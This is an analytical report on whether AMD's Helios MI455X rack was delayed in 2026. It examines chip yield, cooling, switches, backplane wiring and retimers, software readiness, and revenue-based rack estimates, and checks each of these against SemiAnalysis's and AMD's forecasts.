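Helios probably had a production problem in the summer of 2026, and the best evidence points to the wiring between the chips and the switches. On 25 July 2026, five months after SemiAnalysis forecast a delay, Shan and colleagues at the firm reported that rack output was rising slowly and that the connections at the back of the rack were unreliable. The explanations that circulated in February were TSMC's new manufacturing process, overheating and late switches. Later information about the hardware is evidence against all three, though it is weakest against the manufacturing process.

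### The 2-nanometre process

TSMC's N2 process uses a new kind of transistor. A transistor is a tiny switch, and an electrode called the gate turns it on and off. In the older design, FinFET, the gate covers three sides of an upright fin of silicon. In N2, the current flows through thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one, which reduces leakage when the switch is off. This "gate-all-around" design is harder to make because TSMC has to clear out the material between the sheets and then fill the narrow gaps. Flaws in those steps would lower the yield, the share of working dies on a wafer, and AMD would get fewer chips than it had planned.

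Zuhair proposed this explanation in February, based on a remark attributed to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. It is plausible in principle, since new processes often start with low yields. But the spare processing blocks on each compute die offer some protection. According to the hardware site StorageReview, each half of the die has one spare in addition to the 16 blocks AMD needs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each block had a 1% chance of being flawed. Without spares, about 72% of dies would have all 32 blocks working. With one spare in each half, about 98% would be usable. Spares don't help if a die has a flaw outside these blocks or runs too slowly, but they make a moderately bad process much less of a problem.

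The strongest evidence against the N2 explanation comes from SemiAnalysis itself. In July, Shan and colleagues called the MI455X "the most advanced chip that comes out of a fab" and said AMD was the first company to ship 2-nanometre silicon for data centres. AMD also did not have to weaken the product. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* found the rack's final specifications very close to AMD's original projections, with peak computing speed at 2.9 exaflops and memory bandwidth about 21% higher than planned. Computing speed is the more relevant figure, because memory bandwidth depends little on N2. If the compute dies were badly flawed, AMD would often have to lower their clock speed or switch off more blocks, which would reduce computing speed.

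Zuhair also suggested that N2 transistors would make the links between chips harder to build. The layout of the MI455X rules this out, because the circuits that drive those links sit on two separate input/output dies, which TSMC makes on N3P, a version of its 3-nanometre process.

None of this excludes a temporary yield problem early in 2026 that TSMC had fixed by July. If the chip did cause a delay, the fault is at least as likely to have been in the packaging. Shan and colleagues describe the MI455X as the largest module of its type now shipping. Its compute dies are bonded directly on top of two base dies, and small silicon bridges connect the parts that lie side by side. The firm believes that these bridges contain circuits that strengthen the signals passing through them, whereas earlier products had only passive wiring. A bad bond can waste a whole package of good dies. Still, Shan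 and colleagues reported no trouble with the packaging and praised AMD's work on it.

Memory supply is another possible bottleneck on the chip side. Nvidia had asked for unusually fast HBM4, and the memory makers had to rework their products to deliver it. AMD was less exposed because it used more stacks at a lower speed. Shan and colleagues put the data rate at 7.6 gigabits per second for each memory pin in the MI455X and 10.7 in Nvidia's Rubin chip, so AMD could accept parts that Nvidia could not. AMD dropped a planned second tier of slower memory, up to a terabyte for each chip, and blamed tight supply. This made the product a little worse, but AMD no longer had to wait for that memory.

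### Overheating

If the cooling system could not remove enough heat, the chips would slow down or shut off, and AMD would have to redesign the plates and pipes and test them again. The Next Platform reported a cooling problem as a street rumour, SemiAnalysis's February sentence did not mention one, and Norrod denied it.

The published figures make the cooling look demanding but ordinary. According to AMD's numbers in ServeTheHome, the rack needs 385 litres of coolant a minute to remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat. If the coolant absorbs heat about as well as water, it warms by roughly 9°C as it passes through. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 draws about 124 kilowatts, so Helios produces about twice as much heat in a cabinet twice as wide.

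This calculation can't detect a blocked channel or a leaking connector. But Shan and colleagues did not list overheating among the major risks, though they were looking for problems and had no reason to leave it out. They mentioned the cooling because the coolant tubes in the compute trays share a very shallow space with power cables and up to 12 high-speed data cables, which makes the trays awkward to assemble.

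### Late UALink switches

In February, Tom's Hardware raised the possibility that Helios couldn't ship, however good its chips were, because the rack was designed around a switch that didn't exist yet. But it acknowledged that the first Helios racks would send UALink traffic over Ethernet.

Later reports confirm that the initial Helios systems did not depend on UALink switches. In June, *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the machines that appeared around the Computex trade show used UALink over Ethernet (UALoE). The server maker HPE took the same approach. TechRadar's *The AI race explodes as HPE deploys AMD's Helios racks* describes a switch that HPE's Juniper business built for UALoE, and *AMD Helios*, a technical reference page, adds that Juniper developed it with Broadcom.

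The chip's design supports the same conclusion. Its input/output dies can run each lane at 212 gigabits per second for UALoE but only 128 for UALink. AMD must have settled those speeds long before February 2026, because it had working silicon by then.

The lack of UALink switches may still have contributed indirectly, by making AMD depend on another company's Ethernet switch. Shan and colleagues point out that Broadcom was the only company selling a suitable switch chip of the necessary size, the Tomahawk 6. Nvidia designs both its GPUs and its rack switches, so it controls both ends of every link. In Helios, AMD makes the circuits at one end and Broadcom those at the other, so when a link fails the two companies have to work out together which end is responsible.

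### From the chip to the switch

The July account is easier to judge after following one signal through the rack.

The signal starts in an input/output die of the MI455X, where a circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) takes data that arrives on many slow wires and sends it out as one very fast stream. Each stream, called a lane, carries 200 gigabits of data per second. At this speed, Ethernet uses four voltage levels, so each pulse carries two bits. The circuit sends about 100 billion pulses a second, and each pulse occupies about two millimetres of cable.

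Each lane needs one pair of copper wires to send data and another to receive it. Each chip has 72 lanes and so needs 144 pairs, which comes to 10,368 for the rack's 72 chips. The chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack have half the bandwidth and use lanes of the same speed, so Helios needs twice as many pairs for the same number of chips.

The signal passes from the chip's module through a connector at the back of the compute tray into the backplane, a bundle of copper cables that runs up and down the rack. It enters one of the six switch trays through another connector. Inside that tray, a flyover cable carries it over the circuit board to a Tomahawk 6 switch, which sends it back out by a similar route to another chip.

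Copper weakens fast signals much more than slow ones. It also spreads each pulse into its neighbours, and every connector reflects a little of the signal. The receiver has little room for error because it must distinguish four voltage levels. A retimer reads the incoming bits and sends a clean copy, whereas an amplifier would strengthen the noise along with the signal.

AMD put retimers from Broadcom in the switch trays. Nvidia's comparable racks have none in the backplane, even though Shan and colleagues say that signals travel a shorter distance in Helios than in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72. Helios has six switch trays, with half of the compute trays above them and half below, while Nvidia's rack has nine switch trays. If signals need retimers over a shorter path, the weakness is probably in the circuits at either end. Shan and colleagues blame these circuits, AMD's SerDes. They suggest that the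 SerDes may be of poor quality, or that AMD compromised it by making the same lanes support several connection standards. Chen and colleagues had warned about the second risk in June 2025, long before anyone reported a delay.

The number of links that need retimers is less clear. Shan and colleagues write in their summary that up to 85% of the Helios backplane needs them, at more than 550 per rack, but later in the article they give about 85% as the figure for Meta's racks. Most of Meta's order is for a reduced version of the MI455X with half the compute dies and half the memory stacks, in a rack with a quarter of the switching capacity. The retimer count fits the standard rack better, because 85% of that rack's 5,184 lanes would need about 551 retimers if each retimer handled eight lanes. The firm may have applied a percentage it learned about Meta to other customers' racks.

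### Why the wiring slows assembly

Retimers add work because they need tuning. Each has adjustable filters that undo the distortion of a particular path, and the best settings vary with cable length and connector quality. Software can do much of this, but somebody has to check the error rates and investigate the lanes that still fail. Shan and colleagues call it "a very tedious task". If an engineer spent one minute on each of 550 retimers, one after another, a rack would take more than nine hours. Tuning them in parallel would be much faster, so this is closer to an upper limit for the routine part of the work.

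Finding faults is the difficult part, because a lane with too many errors might have a weak transmitter, a dirty connector, a damaged cable, a badly tuned retimer or a bad connection at the switch. A retimer also splits the path in two, and both halves have to work.

AMD uses flyover cables because they lose less of the signal than the copper traces in a circuit board. But workers have to route and plug in each one, and the cables block airflow and get in the way of repairs. Shan and colleagues count 1,728 of them on the switch side, in addition to those in the compute trays.

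That number is exactly a sixth of the rack's 10,368 copper pairs, and the rack has six switch trays, so it could be the cable count for one tray, with one pair in each cable, or for the whole rack, with six pairs in each. The difference matters because small fault rates add up across many cables, as in the earlier example of the rack's 2,592 links. The table below repeats that calculation for both cable counts, again using invented fault rates and assuming that faults are independent.

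| Cables in the rack | Chance that a given cable is faulty | Average faulty cables per rack | Racks with no faulty cable at first assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,728 | 0.1% | 1.7 | 18% |
| 1,728 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 84% |
| 10,368 | 0.1% | 10.4 | Almost none |
| 10,368 | 0.01% | 1.0 | 35% |

A rack with one bad cable can be repaired. If the builder tests each tray before installing it, a fault means repairing one tray instead of searching through a finished rack. The table also shows why output could rise quickly once the supplier made its cables ten times as reliable.

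Faults that appear only after assembly are more expensive to fix. ServeTheHome reports that a compute tray weighs 170 pounds (77 kilograms) and takes about 265 pounds of force to push into place. A switch tray takes 690 pounds of force because it has to connect to the power supply, the coolant and the cable bundles all at once. To replace a flyover cable in a finished rack, technicians have to pull out the switch tray and push it back in. Each time, they reconnect 1,728 copper pairs and may damage one that was working.

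This might be part of what Shan and colleagues meant by "backplane reliability challenges", but they did not describe the faults or give a failure rate. They based their account on "supply chain checks" and on reasoning from the design. The reasoning is easy to follow and makes a slow ramp likely, but it can't show how slow the ramp was. Only the supply-chain information is evidence of what was happening in the factory, and nobody outside the firm can verify it.

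### What happened with Nvidia's GB200

Nvidia had already been through a similar production ramp. Fast Company Middle East quotes a member of the team that built the compute trays for the GB200 and GB300 racks, who recalled that each tray took two to three hours to assemble and at first had "about a 20% chance" of being right the first time. The magazine says that 50 or 60 cables can add 100 to 120 steps to the assembly. If those steps were the only source of mistakes, workers who made an error in just one step out of about 70 would still get four trays out of five wrong.

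Nvidia nevertheless reached volume production. It told investors in August 2024 that it had shipped samples of its Blackwell chips, which the GB200 racks use, in the quarter that ended in July. It had also changed the chip's mask, the pattern used to print the circuits, to improve the yield. In May 2025, it said that its largest cloud customers were each installing nearly 1,000 racks a week on average. Going from samples to very large numbers of racks took between ten months and a little over a year.

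AMD could have been on a similar path. Norrod told The Next Platform and others in February 2026 that Su had already shown the first silicon. Ten months to a year from then would be December 2026 to February 2027. December is in the fourth quarter, for which Su had forecast significant volume, and the whole range is earlier than the second quarter of 2027, the date SemiAnalysis gave.

The comparison is rough. Nvidia lost some time to its faulty mask, and 1,000 racks a week for each large customer is far more than AMD needed to claim high volume. Nvidia's suppliers had also learned a lot by 2026, and AMD could draw on some of that experience. But Nvidia made its own switches and did not need retimers in its backplane.

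Nvidia also abandoned some of the cables that AMD kept. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia originally planned to use flyover cables in its switch trays but changed to circuit-board tracks to make repairs and cooling easier. For its next rack, it removed the cables from the compute tray as well. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) treats this as one of the main changes from the previous generation, and SemiAnalysis expected it to make the new rack's production ramp much faster. By the time Nvidia announced the change, it was too late for AMD to copy it in Helios. Nvidia paid for a redesign to remove these cables, which is good independent evidence that they slow production.

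### Unfinished software

SemiAnalysis had forecast dates for both the mass production of racks and the first production tokens. A finished rack needs software to generate tokens for customers, and in July much of that software was missing.

The MI455X has a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD's programmers had to rewrite much of the low-level code. Shan and colleagues found that basic support was arriving quickly in the open-source programs that most companies use to serve models. None of these programs could yet spread the experts of a large mixture-of-experts model across many MI455X chips, although that is one of the main reasons to buy a rack-scale system. For instance, the published version of SGLang for the MI455X included an AMD communication library that was too old to support the chip. AMD had also missed its July goal for automatic nightly tests on the MI455X, and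 Shan and colleagues heard that the new target was October.

These gaps matter less to AMD's largest customers, which run their own software and employ people to adapt it. Tom Brown, who leads Anthropic's computing work, described using the company's Claude model to get Anthropic's internal serving software running on AMD hardware over a weekend. Smaller customers depend more on the open-source programs, so a working rack could sit underused for some time. They would face a real delay, but it would come from software rather than manufacturing.

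### Whether July confirms February

The July account supports SemiAnalysis's general claim from February. The firm had said that AMD would build Helios in low volume in the second half of 2026 because of manufacturing delays, and in July it described a slow ramp with trouble in the rack's connections. Cables and connectors are part of manufacturing, and the February claim was already about the rack.

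The firm's July account does not support the explanation that Zuhair attributed to Patel. If Patel did blame N2 in February, the firm had shifted the blame from the most advanced part of the chip to the copper behind it by July. The firm might have received better information, or the first problem might have been solved and a second one might have emerged. Either way, someone who believed the February forecast because of N2 would have correctly expected a slow ramp, but for the wrong reason.

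AMD also chose its SerDes and cabling long before February, so neither was news by then, and a difficult design isn't necessarily a delayed one. The two accounts would fit together if AMD had discovered from its first silicon that the signals were too weak and then had to add retimers to the switch trays, a change that could easily add months to the schedule. Shan and colleagues list the retimers among the features of Helios that deserve a second look a year after its announcement, but they don't say when AMD decided to add them, so this explanation remains a guess.

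I would be wrong to count the two articles as independent confirmation, since both come from the same firm and probably from overlapping contacts.

### What AMD answered

Neither AMD nor its suppliers appear to have replied directly to the July account. The day before, AMD had said that Helios was in full production. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that shipments would start in the coming months. Both accounts can be true, because "full production" can mean only that the assembly line is running, not that it has reached its planned rate.

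AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* stresses the resilience of the rack's network, and Cozma and colleagues also describe the network as fault-tolerant. This is believable because each chip has six lanes to each of the twelve switches, so if one switch fails, the chip loses a twelfth of its bandwidth but can still reach all the other chips. That helps an operator keep a damaged rack running. It is less useful to a factory, because a customer who has paid for a complete rack will expect every link to work on delivery.

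*AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026) reports Su's statement that by November the first Helios racks were running customers' models at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Engineers had evidently got the links working well enough for real use. A few working racks at each company would not rule out slow assembly, however, because technicians can give the first racks far more attention than the five-hundredth.

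AMD's profit forecast offers a little more evidence, because a chipmaker that has to throw away many of its chips usually earns less on each sale. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) reports that AMD expected its adjusted gross margin to slip only from 56% in the third quarter to about 55% in the fourth, as production of Helios increased. That makes a serious yield problem with the chips unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about the racks, because the rack builder may initially pay to find and replace bad cables.

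## Whether Helios reached volume in the second half of 2026

Several customers had working Helios racks by early November 2026, and AMD's revenue forecast suggests that output was rising quickly. But Su did not give a number of racks when she reported on the ramp, so in early December it was still unclear whether Helios had reached high volume. The answer also depends on which February statement is being tested, because the speakers made very different claims.

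| Stage | SemiAnalysis | Elangovan (AMD) | Norrod (AMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering samples | Second half of 2026 | No commitment | No commitment |
| Low-volume production | Second half of 2026 | Some MI455X chips ship in the second half of 2026 | Follows from his promise of high volume |
| Mass production ramp | By the second quarter of 2027 | No commitment | Helios ramps in high volume before the end of 2026 |
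| First production tokens | By the second quarter of 2027 | No commitment | No commitment |

If AMD's partners finished 50 racks by the end of December, SemiAnalysis would have been right, because it forecast low-volume production in that half-year. Elangovan would also have been right, because he promised only that the chip would ship, but Norrod would have been wrong. If the partners finished 1,500 racks, both AMD executives would have been right and SemiAnalysis would have been wrong about the ramp. A total of a few hundred racks would be open to dispute, because neither side gave an upper limit for low volume.

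### From samples to the first working racks

Customers were reportedly testing samples in May 2026, earlier than SemiAnalysis had expected engineering samples, which was the second half of the year. But its forecast was about racks, and a customer can test a chip long before it receives a rack.

AMD announced on 23 July that Helios was in full production. The Straits Times reported that shipments would start by the end of the third quarter, so AMD made the announcement before deliveries had begun. According to AMD's launch announcement, OpenAI expected to bring its first Helios racks online in the fourth quarter and to speed up deployment throughout 2027. On that schedule, most of OpenAI's racks would arrive after 2026.

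When AMD published its second-quarter results on 4 August, Su said the company was entering the second half as "Helios begins to ramp". The release named nine companies where the rack "is being deployed", including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and smaller cloud firms such as Vultr. If the shipping date in The Straits Times is correct, few of them could have had a production rack by then. Three months later, Su named only five with racks running. AMD seems to have used "deployed" for customers that had only agreed to take the product.

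Those statements came with the third-quarter results on 3 November. The quarter had ended about nine weeks after the launch, on 26 September according to ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка AMD в ЦОД-сегменте взлетела вдвое* (2026). The table below combines the figures from AMD's August release with those in Blackwood's *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (2026).

| 2026 quarter | AMD's revenue | Rise on the previous quarter | Data-centre revenue | State of Helios, according to AMD |
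|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $11.5 billion | $1.3 billion | $6.7 billion | Launched in July, after the quarter ended |
| Third | $13.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $8.5 billion | Chips shipping in volume, first racks online by early November |
| Fourth (forecast) | About $17 billion | About $3.6 billion | No figure, but faster growth | Deployments to rise substantially |

All of the third-quarter growth came from the data-centre business, since the rest of AMD's revenue stayed at about $4.8 billion. AMD attributed the growth to its EPYC server processors and the launch of the MI450 series, but did not say how much each contributed.

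AMD also beat its own forecast, taking in $13.4 billion after telling investors to expect $13 billion, plus or minus $300 million. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports a reason for this that doesn't depend on Helios being on time. Sales of server processors had more than doubled in a year, when AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%. If those processors made up about half of data-centre revenue, the difference between 80% and 100% growth would be worth over $400 million, which is more than the $377 million by which AMD beat the middle of its forecast. AMD could therefore have shipped fewer MI455X chips than it had planned and still announced a record quarter.

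### What Su said in November

On the November call, Su said that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" in the third quarter. She made a smaller claim about racks, saying that lead customers including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had quickly brought their first ones online.

东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%* (2026) carries an abridged Chinese translation of the call. In it, Su said the Helios ramp was going to plan, but that production of the rack, the MI450 series and the Venice server processor was still at an early stage. She probably did not think, therefore, that Helios was already in high volume. On 3 November, Norrod's promise still depended on what AMD and its partners could build in the remaining eight weeks of the year.

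According to Hsiao (2026), in *AMD expands server CPU ambitions*, AMD reported the first revenue shipments of Helios systems on the call. A company can lend customers test units without recording revenue, so these shipments put Helios at least past the sampling stage.

Su's account is also consistent with two of the dates AMD had given in 2025. OpenAI was due to begin deployment in the second half of 2026, and it had racks running by early November. Oracle was due to begin in the third quarter. It also had racks running by the time of the call, but Su's remarks do not show whether they came online before the end of September, so Oracle could have started a few weeks late.

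SemiAnalysis could reply that its forecast was about racks, and that shipping chips in volume is little evidence about those. This is a good reply for a single quarter, because chips that AMD has booked as sold could sit in a warehouse while technicians look for bad cables. It weakens with each further quarter, because a builder that receives chips faster than it can use them will eventually ask AMD to stop sending them. By November AMD had been building production racks for several months and still forecast a much bigger fourth quarter, so it evidently expected its builders to keep up.

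However, chips that reach a builder in December may not be in working racks at a data centre until the spring, so customers could see the largest increase in working racks in early or mid-2027. That is close to the date SemiAnalysis gave, and both sides might then think they had been right.

### What could speed up or limit the fourth quarter

According to Kovar, Su expected customers to install many more racks in the fourth quarter, once server makers such as Lenovo, Dell, HPE and Supermicro started delivering their own Helios systems. These companies had therefore contributed little or nothing to third-quarter installations. More builders mean more assembly lines and more people to test racks, but a new builder has to learn how to fit the cables and tune the retimers, so its first racks will probably take longer than later ones. Su's forecast depends on several companies getting through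 this stage in the same few weeks.

The supply of parts was another limit. According to 东方财富网, AMD's management acknowledged that demand exceeded supply and was working with suppliers to get more wafers, memory, packaging and substrates, the small boards on which the dies sit. A shortage of any of these could hold back Helios even if rack assembly went perfectly. It would also make a low rack count harder to interpret, because the cause might be a general shortage of memory, for example, rather than the manufacturing delays SemiAnalysis had blamed.

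On 16 November, AMD announced a second chip for Helios, the MI450X. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, describes it as a version with less memory that keeps the rack's throughput. With less memory in each rack, AMD could build more racks from the same memory supply, though it may have just wanted a cheaper model. The MI450X is unlikely to have added many racks by the end of the year because AMD announced it so late.

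AMD's inventory rose to $11.5 billion, mainly because the company was stocking up for its data-centre business. One would expect such a rise either just before a large increase in shipments or if finished chips were waiting for racks, so it does little to show which of the two accounts is right.

### Whether the racks served real users

SemiAnalysis had forecast that Helios would not generate its first production tokens until the second quarter of 2027. AMD's November account is hard to reconcile with that forecast. According to Kovar, Su said, "Customers are now running their latest models and workloads on Helios," and described performance in these first deployments as very strong.

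An AI company might run its latest model without serving real users, for example to compare Helios with Nvidia's racks, to check that the answers are correct, or to create training data for the next model. "Workloads" is broader still and could include training.

Meta's case shows that a working rack can be far from regular use. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Meta said in late October that its first racks were already running. The article calls them "Helion" racks, which is AMD's name for a different product built around the Venice processor. This is probably a slip, because Su listed Meta among the companies using Helios. Meta's statement is helpful because it came from a customer, but Meta was not disinterested, since it announced at the same time that AMD had invested $1 billion in its shares.

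박 cites a Reuters report that Meta was testing early systems. This is consistent with what Meta and Su said, since a rack has to be running before anyone can test it. But it suggests that Meta had not yet finished its checks, which normally have to be done before regular work starts.

Meta's racks might not settle the matter even when they are in full use. Most of Meta's order is for the reduced version of the chip, which Shan and colleagues say is meant for recommendation systems. These systems choose which posts and advertisements a person sees and do not write text, so Meta could use the racks to serve billions of people without generating any production tokens in the usual sense.

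The evidence from Anthropic is also weaker than it first appears, because the engineer who got a model running on AMD hardware in a weekend used a rack of MI355X chips, not Helios, according to the translated transcript of the November call. The example shows that a capable AI company can adapt its software to AMD's chips quickly. But the MI455X has a different instruction set, so Anthropic would have to redo some of the work.

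Microsoft and OpenAI are the most likely sources of production tokens. AMD said in its August release that Microsoft would deploy Helios on Azure, its cloud service, for inference, which means running trained models, with leading AI models. Shan and colleagues believed that OpenAI would be the main user of those racks. If they were right, the five names on Su's list may represent fewer than five separate users. But OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people, which gives it a strong reason to use every working rack.

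That reason applies to the other customers too. A Helios rack costs about $5 million, and AI companies were short of computing power throughout 2026. Once a rack works reliably, its owner loses money every week it serves no users. It would be surprising if five large companies all had racks running by early November and none sent any real traffic to one before April 2027. So SemiAnalysis's forecast about production tokens is probably wrong.

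### How ready the software was

Missing software is the best remaining reason to think SemiAnalysis could still be right about the tokens. In July, Shan and colleagues reviewed AMD's software for the MI455X, from the basic libraries to the programs that serve models, and found gaps at every level.

PyTorch, the open-source library on which most AI software depends, added support for the MI455X to its code in mid-July. The support worked only with a version of ROCm, AMD's software platform, that AMD had not yet released, so anyone who downloaded PyTorch in the normal way could not use it. Some of the most valuable functions, including several that speed up the large multiplications inside a model, were switched off or produced an error.

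The programs that serve models were no further along. Developers of vLLM, one of the two main open-source options, had tried four models on a simulator and on early chips, and the results varied a lot from run to run. SGLang, the other, had an automatic process that built a new version for the MI455X each night but could not test it, because the public project had no MI455X machine. The lack of a machine the day before AMD announced full production suggests that the chips were still scarce.

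It is important to test this kind of software before moving customers to a new machine, because a fault does not always stop the program. Shan and colleagues give an example from the older MI355X. Under certain conditions, a model on that chip wrote fluent but wrong answers and scored zero on a set of school mathematics problems. The software had failed to clear a piece of memory before using it. AMD fixed the fault in June.

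The most important missing feature was the ability to spread a mixture-of-experts model across many chips. Shan and colleagues explain the benefit with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 256 experts in each layer. Each chip must hold 32 of those experts when the model runs on eight chips but only four when it runs on 64, which frees memory for serving more users at once. Nvidia has reported up to 2.28 times as much output from each chip when it spreads a similar model this way.

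This would make Helios expensive to run, but it could still serve users. A company could divide the rack into small groups of chips and run a separate copy of the model on each group, much as it would with ordinary servers. It would get fewer tokens for its money and little benefit from the fast network that distinguishes the rack. But SemiAnalysis had forecast the date of the first production tokens, and tokens produced inefficiently would still meet that definition.

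AMD also had time to catch up. Shan and colleagues thought the feature should work in SGLang once AMD connected some existing code. They had also heard that AMD was trying to bring its delayed automatic tests forward from October to August or September. By November, AMD had released ROCm 10. According to 东方财富网, Su said that it starts large groups of chips faster and keeps long jobs going when something fails. Operators need both improvements for regular service, and AMD would have had less reason to focus on them if its customers were still struggling to run a model at all.

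SemiAnalysis's own benchmark cannot show whether Helios reached volume. The AMD results that Shan and colleagues discussed in July came from the MI355X. A result for the MI455X would show how fast the chip runs with public software, which is useful for smaller customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic use their own software, and they could serve millions of people from Helios before anyone outside benchmarked it.

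### How many racks the forecast would pay for

AMD's fourth-quarter forecast allows a rough estimate of the scale. The company expected revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, which 박 notes was well above analysts' forecast of $16.2 billion. The midpoint is about $3.6 billion more than third-quarter revenue.

*AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price of a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. If the whole increase came from Helios sales at that price, it would represent about 660 to 725 racks, or 47,000 to 52,000 chips. By coincidence, that is about the size of Oracle's first order.

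Some of the increase will have come from Venice rather than Helios, since AMD was also starting to sell Venice in quantity. According to 东方财富网's summary of the call, AMD's revenue from AI chips would overtake its revenue from server processors in the fourth quarter. AI chips must therefore have brought in less than half of the third quarter's $8.5 billion in data-centre revenue, or at most $4.3 billion. If the rest of AMD's business stayed level, data-centre revenue would reach about $12.2 billion in the fourth quarter. AI chips would have to bring in more than half of that, or at least $6.1 billion, which would be a rise of at least $1.8 billion. These estimates ignore the small amount that AMD earns from other data-centre products.

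| Increase in revenue that goes to Helios | Amount | Racks | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, at the top of AMD's forecast | $4.1 billion | 750 to 830 | 54,000 to 60,000 |
| All of it, at the middle of the forecast | $3.6 billion | 660 to 725 | 47,000 to 52,000 |
| All of it, at the bottom of the forecast | $3.1 billion | 570 to 620 | 41,000 to 45,000 |
| Only the smallest increase that lets AI chips overtake server processors | $1.8 billion | 330 to 360 | 24,000 to 26,000 |

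The true number could be higher than any of these. The price covers the whole rack, including Broadcom's switches, the cables and the builder's work. AMD records revenue when it ships to the builder, so it may receive much less than $5 million per rack. If it received, hypothetically, $3.5 million per rack, $3.6 billion would correspond to more than 1,000 racks. Meta's racks contain half as much compute silicon and memory per chip and presumably cost less, which would raise the count further.

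The estimate also covers only the increase between the two quarters, so it leaves out the MI455X chips AMD had already shipped in the third quarter. Sales of the older MI355X may have fallen as customers waited for the new chip, and AMD's PC business was weakening. Helios would have had to bring in more to offset either decline.

Other considerations point to a lower number. Some chips in the family go into eight-chip servers, though Su had expected racks to make up the vast majority of the business. Server processors may have grown faster than the last row of the table assumes. Above all, the number is for racks' worth of chips, and the builders will not have finished all of those racks by the end of December. AMD could also miss the $17 billion forecast.

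It seems reasonable to estimate that AMD shipped enough chips in the fourth quarter to fill roughly 300 to 1,000 racks. Even the low end, about 25 racks a week, is far more than a few early units. It would be odd to call that low-volume production when each rack costs millions of dollars and holds 72 of the most complicated chips on the market.

Whether 660 to 725 racks in the fourth quarter of 2026 would count as high volume depends on the comparison. Nvidia's largest customers were each installing nearly 1,000 racks a week in 2025, so AMD would be far behind by that standard. AMD's own plans are a fairer standard. An analyst on the November call put AMD's planned deployments for 2027 at roughly three gigawatts. At 245 kilowatts a rack, that is about 12,000 racks, or 1,000 a month. AMD's fourth-quarter shipments would average 220 to 240 racks a month, about a quarter of the average rate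 it needs in 2027.

AMD would then be in the middle of its ramp. If SemiAnalysis used "mass production ramp" to mean the start of the increase in output, its date would be at least one quarter too late. If it meant the point at which output reaches the planned rate, it could still be right. Norrod's claim similarly depends on what counts as high volume. A few hundred racks a month would be high volume for a company building its first rack-scale system, but not for one that needs a thousand.

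### How each forecast had fared by early December

No part of the forecasts had clearly failed by 5 December 2026. Elangovan's promise was the easiest to keep, and AMD kept it within nine weeks of launching the chip. The forecasts by Norrod and SemiAnalysis were more informative, but they depended on a quarter that still had three weeks left.

| Forecast | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis: samples and low-volume production in the second half of 2026 | Met | Customers had their first racks running by 3 November. The forecast will look too cautious if fourth-quarter output was high. |
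| SemiAnalysis: mass production ramp only by the second quarter of 2027 | Undecided, probably too late | AMD forecast enough revenue for several hundred racks in the fourth quarter, but many may not be finished until 2027. |
| SemiAnalysis: first production tokens only by the second quarter of 2027 | Undecided, probably wrong | Five companies were running their own models and workloads. None is known to have said that it was serving users from Helios. |
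| SemiAnalysis: manufacturing delays as the cause | Undecided | The firm reported slow rack assembly in July, but nobody has shown that it moved AMD's schedule. |
| Elangovan: MI455X shipments in the second half of 2026 | Met | AMD shipped the chip in the third quarter. |
| Su: first MI450-series revenue in the third quarter | Met | AMD reported revenue shipments in that quarter. |
| Su: significant volume in the fourth quarter | Undecided, probably met | The revenue forecast is hard to reach without it. |
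| Norrod: Helios in high volume in the second half of 2026 | Undecided | In November, Su still described production as early, and AMD had given no rack count. |

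## What the timing meant for AMD, its customers and Nvidia

A two-quarter delay would have greatly shortened the time AMD had to sell Helios as its newest product. AMD releases a new accelerator every year, and Wccftech places the next generation, the MI500, in the second half of 2027. If Helios reached volume at the start of October 2026, the earliest date that fits Su's forecast, AMD would have 9 to 15 months before the MI500 arrived. If Helios reached volume at the start of April 2027, as SemiAnalysis's forecast allows, it would have 3 to 9 months.

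The MI500 would also give customers a reason to wait. Shan and colleagues expect it to link 256 chips across three racks, and OpenAI has already said it plans to use the MI500. A customer that could not get Helios until the summer of 2027 might order fewer Helios racks and save its money and electricity for the MI500.

Still, older chips keep selling after a new one appears. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its new Vera Rubin products brought in $20 billion of that (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), so about $88 billion came from everything else. Customers also wanted more AI chips in 2026 than manufacturers could supply, so AMD could probably have found buyers for late racks.

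The greater danger was that a strong competitor would ship in volume first. That had happened to the MI325X, which AMD began shipping after Nvidia's Blackwell had entered mass production. For Helios, the competitor was Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin chips and 36 Vera processors.

### Which rack came first

In February 2026, as SemiAnalysis was reporting that AMD would be late, rumours spread that Nvidia would ship Rubin early. Tom's Hardware quoted a client note from the investment bank Evercore, which said some people would not be surprised if Rubin shipped by the end of June, three to six months ahead of schedule. The suggested reason was that a ban on sales to China had freed suppliers to work on products for the rest of the world.

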